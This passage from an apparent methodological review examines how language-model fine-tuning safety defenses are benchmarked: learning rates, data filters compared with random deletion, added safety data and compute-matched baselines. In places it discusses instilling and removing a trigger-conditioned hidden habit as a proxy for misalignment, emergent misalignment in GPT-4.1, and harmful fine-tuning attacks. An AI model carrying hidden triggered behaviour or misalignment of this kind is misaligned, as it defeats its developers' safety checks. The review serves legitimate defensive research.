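The default baseline in these experiments updates every weight, but many people fine-tune with LoRA because it needs less memory. When Kim and colleagues trained Llama on Dolly with plain LoRA, harm was 3.72%, compared with 4.62% for tuned full fine-tuning. The difference between LoRA and weight averaging was about six answers out of 520, which could be noise. Weight averaging still did better on jailbreaks, with 37.3% harm compared with 44.4% for LoRA, and it scored almost seven points higher on harmless prompts. But for people who already use LoRA, most of the safety loss that weight averaging was meant to prevent didn't occur.

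A defense from another group shows how much this choice can affect the reported gain. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) propose WSR-Tune, which re-expresses the weights in a coordinate system built from the model's activations on refused requests, then freezes the coordinates that matter most for safety. They compared it with freezing safety-relevant weights in the ordinary coordinates of a safety-trained Llama-2-7B. The harm score is an average over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak.

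| Training | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 53.84% |
| 10% of weights frozen | 33.95% |
| 30% of weights frozen | 21.44% |
| 50% of weights frozen | 18.43% |
| WSR-Tune, 10% frozen | 14.67% |

WSR-Tune beats full fine-tuning by 39 points but beats freezing half the weights by less than 4. When both methods freeze 10%, WSR-Tune leads by 19 points, so the new coordinates do appear to help. However, this comparison includes no task scores, and a model with half its weights frozen may have learned less.

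LoRA doesn't guarantee safety either. *SaLoRA* (2025) reports that plain LoRA and variants such as PiSSA weakened alignment even when the training data were harmless. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), models trained with plain LoRA on data that included harmful examples complied with more than 70% of harmful requests.

The learning rate matters too, because LoRA usually needs a higher one than full fine-tuning. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), which trains models to refuse, uses 10⁻⁵ for LoRA and 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning. In its experiments, too high a rate made full fine-tuning erase earlier skills, while too low a rate made LoRA learn slowly. If researchers reuse the rate from full fine-tuning, a LoRA baseline can look safe because it has hardly learned anything. Kim, Kwak and colleagues give no MT-Bench score for their LoRA model in that comparison, so undertraining could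 explain part of its 3.72%.

### The price of a low learning rate

Guan and colleagues also varied the learning rate when they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 most unusual Dolly examples. Harmfulness rose with the learning rate and levelled off above about 5 × 10⁻⁵. They suggest that a lower rate could be a simple and effective protection, but they didn't include it in their tests of protective measures, which covered screening the data, adding safety examples, and using Lisa. With only 100 examples, a low rate might also have kept the model from learning much.

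In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train three models on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, translation and programming, at learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. In all three models, the higher rate eroded safety much more on most tasks. It also gave better accuracy on most tasks, so a customer who picks a learning rate by accuracy alone will tend to pick the more damaging one.

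Even at a low learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, Mistral-7B-Instruct became substantially less safe. Its harmful-response rate before fine-tuning was 65.5% on one test, compared with 12.8% for Llama-3-8B and 9.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Earlier researchers had concluded that well-meaning users were unlikely to make a model harmful by training it on a specific task. *DataRx* suggests they concluded this because they used low learning rates and models that were safer to begin with.

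DataRx is a method for choosing which safety examples to add to the training data. Its main tests all use the higher learning rate. For Llama-3-8B, average harm was 20.2% without a defense and 13.7% with examples DataRx chose from the BeaverTails dataset. An undefended run at the lower rate might also have reached 13.7%, but probably with lower accuracy. The main comparison should have included that run, because the earlier experiment had shown how strongly the learning rate affects safety.

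How well some defenses work also depends on the learning rate. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, to train Llama-2-7B-Chat to sort news stories. Their method, AsFT, penalizes weight changes that depart from the direction between the model's weights before and after alignment. They compared it with SafeInstr, which adds safety examples to the data, and BEA, which adds safety examples containing a hidden trigger. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the results were as follows.

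| Method | Harmful-response rate | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 17.6% | 84.3% |
| SafeInstr | 16.8% | 84.3% |
| BEA | 16.4% | 84.4% |
| AsFT | 4.0% | 84.3% |

Yang and colleagues found that SafeInstr and BEA, which look almost useless here, worked well within a narrow range of learning rates, but that harm rose quickly outside it. AsFT kept harm low over a wider range, and its penalty worked at any strength from 0.1 to 10.

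This robustness helps anyone who can't try many settings, but a method can have it without being safer than the others when each runs at its best learning rate. Results at a single learning rate can't distinguish these two advantages. To test for the second, researchers would have to tune every method, including plain fine-tuning. The GPT-4o run at a reduced learning rate suggests that plain fine-tuning can compete with the defenses.

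### When the learning rate is too low

The opposite mistake can occur when researchers want training to change a model's behavior. Some give a model a bad habit, as a stand-in for hidden misalignment, and test whether ordinary training removes it. If it doesn't, they may conclude that the habit is hard to remove, or that removing it takes a specialized method.

One series of experiments tested this on harmless habits in a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one setting, the prompt told the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats if it was 1. Mentioning cats stood in for the bad habit. The researchers trained the model only on prompts with the flag at 0, using answers that mentioned elephants, which the model already gave to those prompts. They then tested whether the model also mentioned elephants when the flag was 1.

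They trained with LoRA at rates from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, and expected a rate N times lower to need about N times as many steps. But in several settings where a high rate removed the habit in S steps, a rate N times lower failed to remove it in 6NS steps, and sometimes in 50NS. N ranged from 6 to 30. With N = 10 and S = 100, for instance, the low rate would be expected to need about 1,000 steps but would still fail after 6,000.

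The number of steps needed also varied by a factor of up to about four between random seeds. Chance could therefore explain the smallest gaps between the high and low rates, but not the largest.

It may seem that steps times learning rate should measure the dose. In plain gradient descent, each step changes the weights by −αg, where α is the learning rate and g is the gradient. If g stayed the same for T steps, the total change would be −αTg, and only the product αT would matter. Real training differs in at least three ways:

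- **The gradient shrinks.** Once the model gives the right answers on the training prompts, little error remains to correct, and further small steps change it less and less. In these experiments the model gave nearly the right answers from the start.
- **Batches are noisy.** Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, and the random parts partly cancel. Their total effect is about ασ√T, where σ is the size of the noise in one gradient. If αT is held at a constant c, this equals σ√(αc). A rate ten times higher therefore produces about three times as much random movement for the same product.
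- **Large steps overshoot.** Where the loss has the shape ½λx², each step multiplies x by 1 − αλ. If αλ is above 2, x grows with every step, and the model leaves a narrow valley in which it would have settled at a lower rate.

The researchers used the Adam optimizer, which rescales the gradients, so these formulas apply only roughly. The experiments don't show which effect was responsible.

The result fits Kim, Kwak and colleagues' finding that a lower learning rate preserved safety even over more epochs. In both cases, training at a high rate changed behavior on prompts unlike the training data, and more steps at a low rate did not produce the same change. That wider change is a harm when a company fine-tunes a chatbot, but it is the goal when someone is trying to remove a hidden habit. The pattern may not hold for every kind of data, since the learning-rate schedule hardly mattered in the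 earlier experiment on risky financial advice.

High learning rates also damaged the models' abilities. The researchers chose checkpoints that had lost less than 10% of their score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but many of the models still got worse at olympiad problems or at following instructions. A little more training often restored most of the lost ability. In the elephant setting, they trained the model for ten steps, with four olympiad examples per step, and it recovered much of its accuracy without returning to the old habit. They take this as tentative evidence that the high rate had suppressed the abilities rather than erased them. They recommend trying rates about ten times higher than usual before concluding that a habit resists training. The attacker's learning rate can also decide the result of tests of whether a defense lasts.

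## Do safety data filters beat deleting examples at random?

Some defenses change the training data but not the training procedure. A filter gives each training example a risk score and deletes the highest-scoring examples before ordinary fine-tuning. It targets both openly harmful material and harmless-looking examples that erode safety, like the unusual Dolly examples that Guan and colleagues studied. But deleting examples also shortens training, so the model may stay safe simply because it trained less.

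### How filters score examples

Most filters compare each example with two small reference sets. Both contain the same harmful requests, but one pairs them with refusals and the other with answers that comply. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (LARF), compare the model's internal activations. They scale the weights of one layer at a time up and down by 10% or 20% and pick the layer where this changes the number of refusals most. At that layer, they average the activations over 100 refusals to get a vector s, and over 100 compliant answers to get a vector u. An example with activations r then has the risk score

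cos(r, u) − cos(r, s),

where cos is cosine similarity. The score is high if the example looks more like compliance than refusal from inside the model. An older method, Bi-Anchoring, makes the same comparison with gradients. It rates an example as risky if training on it would move the weights in much the same direction as training on harmful answers.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, learn the scores instead. They give each example i an adjustable weight σᵢ, and search for the weights that minimize

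L_safe(θ*), where θ* minimizes Σ σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ).

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, θ* is the model trained on the weighted data, and L_safe is that model's loss on a separate set of safe examples. An example's weight falls if learning it conflicts with fitting the safe set. After the search, SEAL keeps the examples with the highest weights and deletes the rest.

All these scores depend on the model that computes them. Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, therefore average scores from three models. For each one, they find the 16 main directions of the activations on refusals and the 16 main directions on compliant answers. If the columns of a matrix U are 16 such directions, the share of an activation vector h that lies along them is

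φ(h, U) = ‖UUᵀh‖² / ‖h‖².

An example's risk is its share along the compliant directions minus its share along the refusal directions. For example, shares of 70% and 50% give a risk of 0.2. The shares can add up to more than 100% because the two sets of directions overlap. Real scores are much closer together. On Alpaca, the average was 0.032, and a score of about 0.047 was enough to put an example in the riskiest fifth.

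### What deletion does to the length of training

A filter that deletes examples also shortens training unless the researchers add epochs to compensate. With 10,000 examples in batches of 20, an epoch takes 500 steps. Deleting 30% of the examples leaves 7,000, so an epoch takes 350 steps, and the filtered model trains for 30% fewer steps than the unfiltered one.

Two controls deal with this. A random-subset control deletes 3,000 examples at random and also trains for 350 steps. It differs from the filtered run only in which examples are deleted, so comparing the two shows whether deleting by score works better than random deletion. A step-matched run trains on the 7,000 examples left after filtering for the original 500 steps, which shows whether the filtered data are still safer when the customer trains for as long as planned. The numbers below are invented.

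| Invented run | Steps | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 examples | 500 | 40% |
| 3,000 deleted at random | 350 | 30% |
| 3,000 deleted by the filter | 350 | 20% |
| 3,000 deleted by the filter, longer training | 500 | 26% |

The filter seems to cut harm by 20 points, but deleting examples at random cuts it by 10, so the choice of examples accounts for the other 10. At the full training length, the filter's benefit is 14 points.

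The step-matched run has to repeat some examples, because in 500 steps it draws 10,000 from a set of 7,000. An alternative is to stop the unfiltered run after 350 steps. If training lasts a single epoch and the examples are in random order, this is almost the same as random deletion, because the run never reaches a random 30% of the examples. The main difference is that the learning rate hasn't finished its planned decline when the run stops.

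### DataShield passes the random control

Wu and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Microsoft's Phi-3-medium on Alpaca for one epoch. Each filter deleted 20% of the examples. GPT-4o graded the models' answers to harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or 5 counted as harmful. The last column measures general usefulness. It gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the fine-tuned model's answer to an ordinary instruction over the answer from the model before fine-tuning.

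| Data | Harmful-response rate | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 62.0% | 68.2% |
| Random deletion | 59.1% | 66.5% |
| Bi-Anchoring | 37.1% | 65.4% |
| SEAL | 34.2% | 65.8% |
| LARF | 26.3% | 66.2% |
| SOT | 25.1% | 66.0% |
| DataShield | 17.2% | 67.8% |

(SOT favors examples that resemble a safe dataset and differ from a harmful one.)

DataShield lowers the harm rate by 44.8 points, while random deletion lowers it by only 2.9. Even that small drop may be noise, since it disappeared when Wu and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the answers instead. With that grader, the harm rate was 60.4% both with all the data and after random deletion, but 16.2% with DataShield.

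The paper doesn't list step counts, but they should be the same for all the filters and for random deletion, since each run trains for one epoch on 80% of the data with the same batch settings. SOT could be an exception, because its original version weights examples differently as well as dropping some.

Random deletion helped other models more. When Google's Gemma-3-12B was trained on Dolly, its harmful-response rate was 31.2% with all the data, 22.7% after random deletion and 5.5% with DataShield. About a third of DataShield's apparent benefit for this model therefore came from training on fewer examples.

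Wu and colleagues did not run a step-matched version of the deletion test, but they did try a variant of DataShield that keeps every example and excludes only the riskiest fifth of the text segments from the loss. The model still reads those segments but doesn't learn to produce them. On Alpaca, this variant left Phi-3-medium with a harmful-response rate of 11.2%, compared with 58.2% when they excluded segments at random. Fewer training steps can't explain that gap, because the number of steps stays the same when no examples are deleted.

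Wu and colleagues also varied the share of examples they deleted. They don't name the dataset for the Phi-3-medium results below, but the figures fit Alpaca.

| Examples deleted | Random deletion | DataShield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60.8% | 28.7% |
| 40% | 52.1% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 38.2% | 8.1% |
| 80% | 33.1% | 5.8% |

Because each run lasts one epoch, the middle column shows roughly what early stopping would achieve. Training on a random fifth of the data nearly halves the harm, but DataShield reduces it further by deleting only a tenth. The result reverses for Gemma-3-12B, where deleting 80% at random gave 10.4%, compared with 14.2% after DataShield deleted 10%.

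The sweep has no task scores, but tests on two more specialized datasets, one of programming and one of math, do. Wu and colleagues trained four models on each dataset after deleting a fifth of the examples, chosen either by DataShield or at random. In all eight comparisons, the model trained on DataShield-filtered data was both safer and slightly better at the task. If DataShield worked by preventing learning in general, its models should have had lower task scores.

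The evidence that DataShield beats earlier filters is weaker than the evidence that it beats random deletion. The main comparison tests how well scores from some models transfer to others, and Wu and colleagues designed DataShield for such transfer. They also ran a comparison on Dolly in which the earlier filters could use the model being fine-tuned. For Phi-3-medium, this improved SOT's result from 26.7% to 19.8%, close to DataShield's 19.1%. On the other three models, DataShield still beat the best earlier filter by 4 to 9 points.

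### SEAL's margin depends on how much data it keeps

Shen and colleagues report that SEAL beats random selection in win rate by 8.5% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and by 9.7% on Merlinite-7B, a model derived from Mistral. For each test prompt, GPT-4 picks the better of two answers, one from the model under test and one from a model fine-tuned on all the data. The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4 picks the tested model's answer, so 50% means the two models are equally good.

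The training set combined 90,000 ordinary instructions with 22,000 potentially unsafe examples, and both SEAL and random selection kept 80% of it.

| Test | Llama, random | Llama, SEAL | Merlinite, random | Merlinite, SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless conversations | 50.8% | 60.2% | 60.0% | 76.7% |
| Harmful requests | 56.3% | 69.3% | 50.0% | 61.5% |
| General instructions | 50.8% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 55.8% |

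The reported margins average all three tests, although the last one measures ordinary usefulness. On the first two tests alone, SEAL's lead is larger, about 11 points for Llama and 14 for Merlinite.

A win rate doesn't measure how many harmful answers a model gives. In an example from the paper, both models refuse to help hack a company's database, and the plain refusal beats the one that adds that the user can find tutorials online. A model could therefore win most of its comparisons against another model that also refuses nearly everything.

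SEAL's lead over random selection on Merlinite disappears when both keep much less data. The table shows the gain in win rate over training on all the data, averaged over the two safety tests. Shen and colleagues used a smaller model, Phi-3-mini, to learn the SEAL weights in these runs.

| Data kept | Safety gain | Gain on general instructions | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL, 80% | 19.1 | 5.8 | 33 hours |
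| Random, 80% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 13 hours |
| SEAL, 20% | 14.2 | 3.3 | 23 hours |
| Random, 20% | 15.2 | 2.9 | 3 hours |

A random fifth of the data contains the same proportion of unsafe examples as the full set. It nevertheless made the model about as safe as SEAL's chosen fifth, presumably because there was so little training. If we let random selection use its best size for safety, SEAL's advantage falls from 14.1 points to 3.9. SEAL at 80% still wins on both measures, but a customer might prefer to spend 3 hours rather than 33. (The time spent learning the weights is a one-time cost for each dataset.)

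SEAL gave little benefit over random selection when the training data were harmless. Shen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 90% of a clean instruction set, chosen either by SEAL or at random. SEAL's average win rate was 0.7 points higher than random selection's, but its win rate on harmful requests was 0.9 points lower.

### Smaller gains on specialized tasks

Li and colleagues also included a random control. They trained three models on 10,000 programming, medical or math examples. Each filter deleted 2,000 of these. Every run lasted three epochs, so the filtered and random runs had the same number of steps. GPT-4o graded answers to 400 harmful requests, and only answers with the worst grade counted as harmful. The table averages the results over the three models.

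| Training data | Random | LARF | SEAL | Bi-Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 26.7% | 21.3% | 25.8% | 23.1% |
| Medical questions | 22.0% | 19.8% | 22.9% | 25.3% |
| Mathematics | 19.8% | 19.3% | 20.3% | 20.0% |
| All three | 22.8% | 20.1% | 23.0% | 22.8% |

LARF was never worse than random deletion in the nine pairings of model and task, but its lead was below one point in five of them and at most 6 points in the rest. With 400 requests, each rate has a standard error of about two points. SEAL and the gradient-based Bi-Anchoring did no better than random deletion on average. For Llama-3.1-8B on medical data, both were clearly worse, at 18.0% and 20.5% compared with 11.0% for random deletion.

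These results seem to conflict with those on Alpaca, where Wu and colleagues found that the same two filters cut harm by more than 20 points compared with random deletion. Differences between the datasets probably explain much of this. Alpaca mixes many kinds of instructions, and some damage safety far more than others. Math problems are more uniform, so it matters less which ones a filter deletes. Wu and colleagues also found much smaller gains on math data than on programming data. With math data, Phi-3-medium's harmful-response rate was 2.7% after random deletion and 1.2% with DataShield.

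Li and colleagues don't report a run with all 10,000 examples, so their results show how much the choice of examples matters, but not how much safer the models became from training on fewer.

### When the filter deletes long answers

Two runs with equal numbers of examples and steps can still use different amounts of text. Li and colleagues found that the 1,000 Alpaca answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored as riskiest averaged 354 tokens, compared with 138 for the whole dataset and 47 for the 1,000 safest. Risky answers were also more likely to be lists of points.

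In a set of 10,000 answers averaging 138 tokens, deleting 1,000 answers of 354 tokens each would remove 10% of the examples but 26% of the text. Random deletion would remove about 10% of both, so the random-subset control wouldn't correct for the filtered model having less text to learn from. If the filter deletes mostly short answers, the error is reversed, because random deletion then removes more text than the filter does.

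The same problem affects tests of whether a risk score works. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately on the riskiest 1,000 Alpaca answers, a random 1,000 and the safest 1,000. On one benchmark, the harmful-response rates were 35.5%, 15.0% and 0%. But the riskiest set has more than seven times as much answer text as the safest, so the difference between their rates may partly reflect the amount of training text.

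For a fairer control, researchers would delete a random example of about the same length for each one the filter deletes. This would keep the numbers of examples, training steps and tokens nearly equal. If the control worked as well as the filter, a rule that deletes long answers could replace the filter. Neither Li and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report such a control.

### Choosing which safety examples to add

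Developers can mix safety examples into the customer's data instead of deleting risky ones. This requires extra data and computation, but researchers can use the same kind of random control to test whether carefully chosen safety examples protect the model better than an equal number chosen at random.

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) select safety examples with a method they call behavior-aware sampling. They started from about 2,500 examples, including both refusals of harmful requests and safe answers to ordinary questions. The refusals protected the model best in a preliminary test, so the method picks only those. One version draws them evenly from different categories of harm.

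Pham and colleagues added the chosen examples to 20,000 examples from Alpaca and trained Llama-2-7B for three epochs. A separate model scored Llama's answers to 700 harmful requests from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). With no safety examples, the average score was 2.37.

| Safety examples added | Random | Refusals from every category |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
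| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The advantage over random selection is largest at 150 examples, where the harm score is 20% lower. Even there, random examples provide three quarters of the total improvement. About 55 more random examples would have closed the gap, judging by linear interpolation between the random results at 150 and 250. The two methods are nearly equal at 1,000 examples, which is unsurprising because a random draw of that size already takes 40% of the pool.

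The paper's headline claim is that harm falls by up to 41% with 0.05% more data. The 41% appears to come from a version that scored 1.39 with 100 added examples. That score is 41% below the score with no safety data, but only 24% below the score with 100 random examples. Also, 100 examples are 0.5% of 20,000, not 0.05%.

Developers can also choose the safety examples earlier, when they first align the model. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, suspected that alignment wears off faster if the alignment data resemble the customer's data. They aligned base models that had not yet learned to refuse, using 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples from a pool of about 7,700. For each later fine-tuning task, they chose the examples most similar to the task data, the least similar ones, or a random selection.

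They then fine-tuned each aligned model on four datasets, two chosen to damage safety and two ordinary ones. The table gives the harmful-response rate after fine-tuning, averaged over all four datasets and both amounts of alignment data.

| Model | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.4% | 59.5% | 57.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 74.2% | 71.8% | 67.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 81.3% | 77.3% | 71.3% |
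| Gemma-2-9B | 67.1% | 66.9% | 62.5% |

The least similar examples beat random ones by 1.6 to 6 points on average. Most of the differences are small for a test of this size, but the least similar examples did better in 30 of the 32 comparisons, so the effect is probably real. For Llama-2-7B, most of the advantage comes from one comparison, an 11-point gap after alignment on 1,000 examples and fine-tuning on Alpaca. The other seven range from 1.7 points in favor of the least similar examples to 3 points against them.

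Hsiung and colleagues emphasize a reduction of up to 10.33 points, but this compares the least similar examples with the most similar ones. For example, after Llama-2-13B was trained on conversation summaries, the rate was 70.0% with the least similar examples and 80.3% with the most similar. Random examples gave 76.3%, so the gain over random was 6.3 points. Some of the models aligned on the least similar data were also safer before any fine-tuning. With 1,000 alignment examples, Llama-2-13B started at 24.7%, compared with 28.7% for random examples, so part of its later lead reflects better initial alignment rather than slower erosion.

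The number of safety examples often mattered more than which ones were chosen. When Llama-2-7B was later fine-tuned on conversation summaries, using 5,000 random alignment examples instead of 1,000 lowered harm by 12 points. Choosing the examples least similar to the summaries lowered it by only one more point.

### Random selection in general instruction tuning

Random selection is also hard to beat outside safety research. In *Random Selection is Almost All You Need* (2024), Xia and colleagues tested several methods for selecting instruction data from two pools of about a million examples each. Nearly all struggled to do significantly better than a random sample of the same size. This is a good reason to include a random control in any study of data selection, but it doesn't imply that safety filters will do no better than random deletion.

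Many examples in a large pool of instructions teach similar skills, so one can replace another with little loss. But damage to safety can be concentrated in a few examples, like the 100 Dolly examples that did more harm than the full dataset. A filter that finds such examples can prevent much of the damage by deleting very little data.

A random sample is also representative of the pool. That helps when the goal is broad ability, because the sample covers many topics. But if a fifth of the pool is unsafe, about a fifth of the sample will be too.

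Improving general performance and preserving safety can favor opposite choices of data. Xia and colleagues found that selecting longer examples reliably improved general performance, especially for weaker base models. But in Li and colleagues' experiments, long answers were the most associated with a loss of safety.

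## Does the defended model receive extra data, computation or instructions?

In Pham and colleagues' experiments, random safety examples achieved most of what carefully chosen ones did. A model that gets no safety examples is therefore a weak baseline for a defense that uses them. An ordinarily trained model can also be a weak baseline because some defenses use two or three times as much computation per training step. A data-matched baseline gets as much extra data as the defended model, and a compute-matched baseline gets the same total computation. Instructions can differ too, since one popular defense adds a sentence to every training prompt.

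### Counting the computation

To learn from a batch, a training program runs the text forward through the model to get predictions, then works backward through the layers to find how each weight should change. If one pass means both of these together, the cost of a training run is roughly

cost = steps × tokens per step × passes per token + data preparation.

Preparing data, such as by writing or scoring examples, can take longer than training. Learning SEAL's weights took about 20 hours, while training on a random 80% of the same data took 13.

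Vaccine and Booster both act during the alignment phase and need extra passes through the model. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) uses one pass to find the small change to the model's activations that would most increase its error on refusals, and a second to train the model with that change in place. On Llama-2-7B, a step took 0.73 seconds, compared with 0.37 for ordinary alignment.

Booster minimizes

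f(w) + λ [h(w) − h(w′)], where w′ = w − α ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖.

Here f is the loss on refusals, h is the loss on harmful answers, and w′ is the weights after one simulated step of harmful training. The bracketed term measures how much the model would learn from that step. Each update needs three passes, one for the gradient of f at w and two for the gradients of h at w and w′.

*Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) aligned Llama-2-7B on 5,000 refusals in batches of 10 for 20 epochs, or 10,000 steps. Each step takes three passes, so the same computation would cover about 30,000 ordinary steps, or 60 epochs, and slightly more based on the measured times. The last two columns below show the results after fine-tuning on 1,000 film-review classification examples, a tenth of them replaced by harmful ones.

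| Alignment method | Time | Ordinary steps in that time | Harmful-response rate | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.54 hours | 10,000 | 33.7% | 93.1% |
| Vaccine | 1.06 hours | 19,600 | 28.3% | 93.7% |
| Booster | 1.86 hours | 34,400 | 8.3% | 93.2% |
| RepNoise | 2.69 hours | 49,800 | 32.1% | 93.0% |

RepNoise trains the model so that its internal representation of harmful text resembles random noise. It took the most time and, like Booster, used harmful examples that ordinary alignment didn't have, yet it barely reduced harm. Evidently, whether extra computation and harmful data make a model safer depends on how they are used, which counts in Booster's favor. What ordinary alignment would have achieved in 1.86 hours is still unknown.

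Repeating the same 5,000 refusals for 60 epochs might have achieved little. Huang and colleagues suspect that ordinary alignment already overfits at 20 epochs and teaches the model to refuse harmless questions. Training on new refusals would probably help more. In a test with 500 refusals instead of the main experiment's 5,000, the harmful-response rate rose from 28.3% to 60.2% for Vaccine and from 8.3% to 26.6% for Booster. The test left out ordinary alignment, but it suggests that ordinary alignment on 15,000 different refusals could be competitive with Booster. Such a run would use the same computation as Booster but more data.

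Booster's own data advantage matters less than it seems to. The default setting uses 5,000 harmful examples, but 50 were enough to bring the harmful-response rate down to 5.1%, compared with 54.0% for 20 examples. A baseline trained with 50 more refusals would hardly differ from the existing one. Even with 50 examples, Booster still uses more computation, because each step takes three passes.

Both papers defend the added computation on the grounds that a provider aligns a model once and can then fine-tune it for any number of customers. In these experiments, Booster added 1.32 hours to alignment, while each fine-tuning run took 0.10 hours. A defense that doubled the computation for fine-tuning would therefore add more than Booster after 14 customers. This is a good reason to prefer Booster to such a defense, but longer ordinary alignment would also be done only once, so the argument doesn't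 justify omitting it as a baseline.

The formula leaves out memory, and a method can't run without enough of it. Booster needed 8.5 gigabytes more memory than ordinary alignment. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) criticizes Vaccine's memory use and reduces it by disturbing only selected layers, although the Vaccine paper measured an overhead of only about 0.1 gigabytes on Llama-2-7B.

### Safety data compared with no safety data

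When a defense mixes safety examples into the customer's data, its improvement over plain fine-tuning includes both the benefit of having any safety data and the benefit of that method's particular data. Ordinary stored examples can already reduce harm substantially. In Kim, Kwak and colleagues' experiments, rehearsing them removed about as much harm on Dolly as better training settings did.

*GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) reports that its method reduced the harmful-response rate of Llama-3-8B from 6.28% to 0.58%. Developers rarely publish the data they used for alignment, so GR-SAP has the model write a substitute by inventing safety-related requests and answering them. Filters remove requests that are garbled, repetitive or off-topic, and a guardrail model (a classifier for unsafe text) flags answers that comply with harmful requests. Fang and colleagues replace those answers with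 safe ones.

In the main experiments, a tenth of the training examples came from this set. They replaced task examples, so the total number was the same with and without GR-SAP. But the 6.28% comes from a model fine-tuned without safety data. Fang and colleagues also tried two public safety datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails, in the same proportion. For OLMo 2, they also tried the original alignment data, which its developers had published. The rates below are averages over five fine-tuning tasks.

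| Safety data mixed in | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| BeaverTails | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
| Aegis | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| Original alignment data | 0.60% | – | – | – |
| GR-SAP | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |

GR-SAP's better results than BeaverTails are weak evidence for it, because on three of the four models BeaverTails was much worse than no safety data. BeaverTails contains unsafe answers as well as safe ones, and Fang and colleagues attribute the damage to low-quality or noisy examples. Aegis, the stronger baseline, provided 47% of GR-SAP's improvement on Llama 3 and 81% on Qwen2.5. Mistral was slightly safer with Aegis than with GR-SAP and lost less accuracy on some tasks. For example, its accuracy on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to,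 was 82.4% without safety data, 80.8% with Aegis and 73.1% with GR-SAP. Aegis made OLMo 2 less safe, so GR-SAP's main advantage over Aegis is that it helped on every model.

The 10% share may also favor GR-SAP, because Fang and colleagues picked it after testing several shares of GR-SAP data on OLMo 2 and Llama 3. When Llama 3 was trained on GSM8K, raising the share to 30% increased its harmful-response rate on one jailbreak test from 0.86% to 8.07%. Aegis might do best at a different share.

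In a further experiment on Llama 3, most of GR-SAP's benefit came from replacing the unsafe answers in the safety data the model had written. The average rate was 6.28% without safety data and 5.91% with the model's raw requests and answers. Filtering the requests left it at 5.99%. Dropping the unsafe answers brought it to 4.99%, and replacing them with safe ones brought it to 0.58%.

The final version also uses equal numbers of corrected and uncorrected examples where possible, although usually fewer than a tenth of the model's answers are unsafe. The benefit could therefore come from good refusals of difficult requests, whoever wrote the requests. A fairer test would have the model answer requests from Aegis, correct the unsafe answers in the same way, and include the same number of hard cases.

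### The same number of examples

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a data-matched baseline can change the interpretation of a result. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that express unpopular tastes in art and music, which made it broadly misaligned. They then trained it on 2,000 examples of a self-recognition task, in which it had to identify which of two article summaries it had written.

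Self-recognition training nearly restored the model's original alignment. The model's average misalignment over four tests had been 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.03 for the original model. Training on 2,000 examples of correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general-knowledge questions worked about as well, and all four datasets lowered the score to between 0.05 and 0.08. Without those three baselines, self-recognition training would have seemed to work by acting on the model's sense of identity.

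The four datasets differed more in their effects when Tagade and colleagues used them before the bad training, as prevention. Only the self-recognition dataset lowered GPT-4.1's misalignment on every test. The datasets had the same number of examples, but the self-recognition dataset probably contained more text, since each of its examples includes an article and two summaries.

In another experiment, Tagade and colleagues mixed self-reports, the model's answers to questions about itself, into the bad data. This reduced misalignment more than mixing in ordinary harmless examples or using inoculation prompting. They note that they compared the methods' effectiveness, not the resources they require. Inoculation prompting adds no examples. If self-reports make up a third of the final mixture, a set of 6,000 bad examples would need 3,000 self-reports, which would make the dataset 50% larger and,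 at the same batch size, add 50% more steps to each epoch.

The comparison with ordinary harmless examples is fairer, because the self-reports and the harmless examples made up the same shares of their training mixtures. It suggests that the content of the self-reports matters, though it covers only one model and one dataset. Combining self-reports with inoculation worked better than either alone, so a developer who can obtain the extra data can use both.

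### Asking for the bad behavior

Inoculation prompting involves instructing a model to produce the unwanted behavior during training, then leaving out that instruction when people use the model. Researchers hope the model will learn to behave badly only when instructed to.

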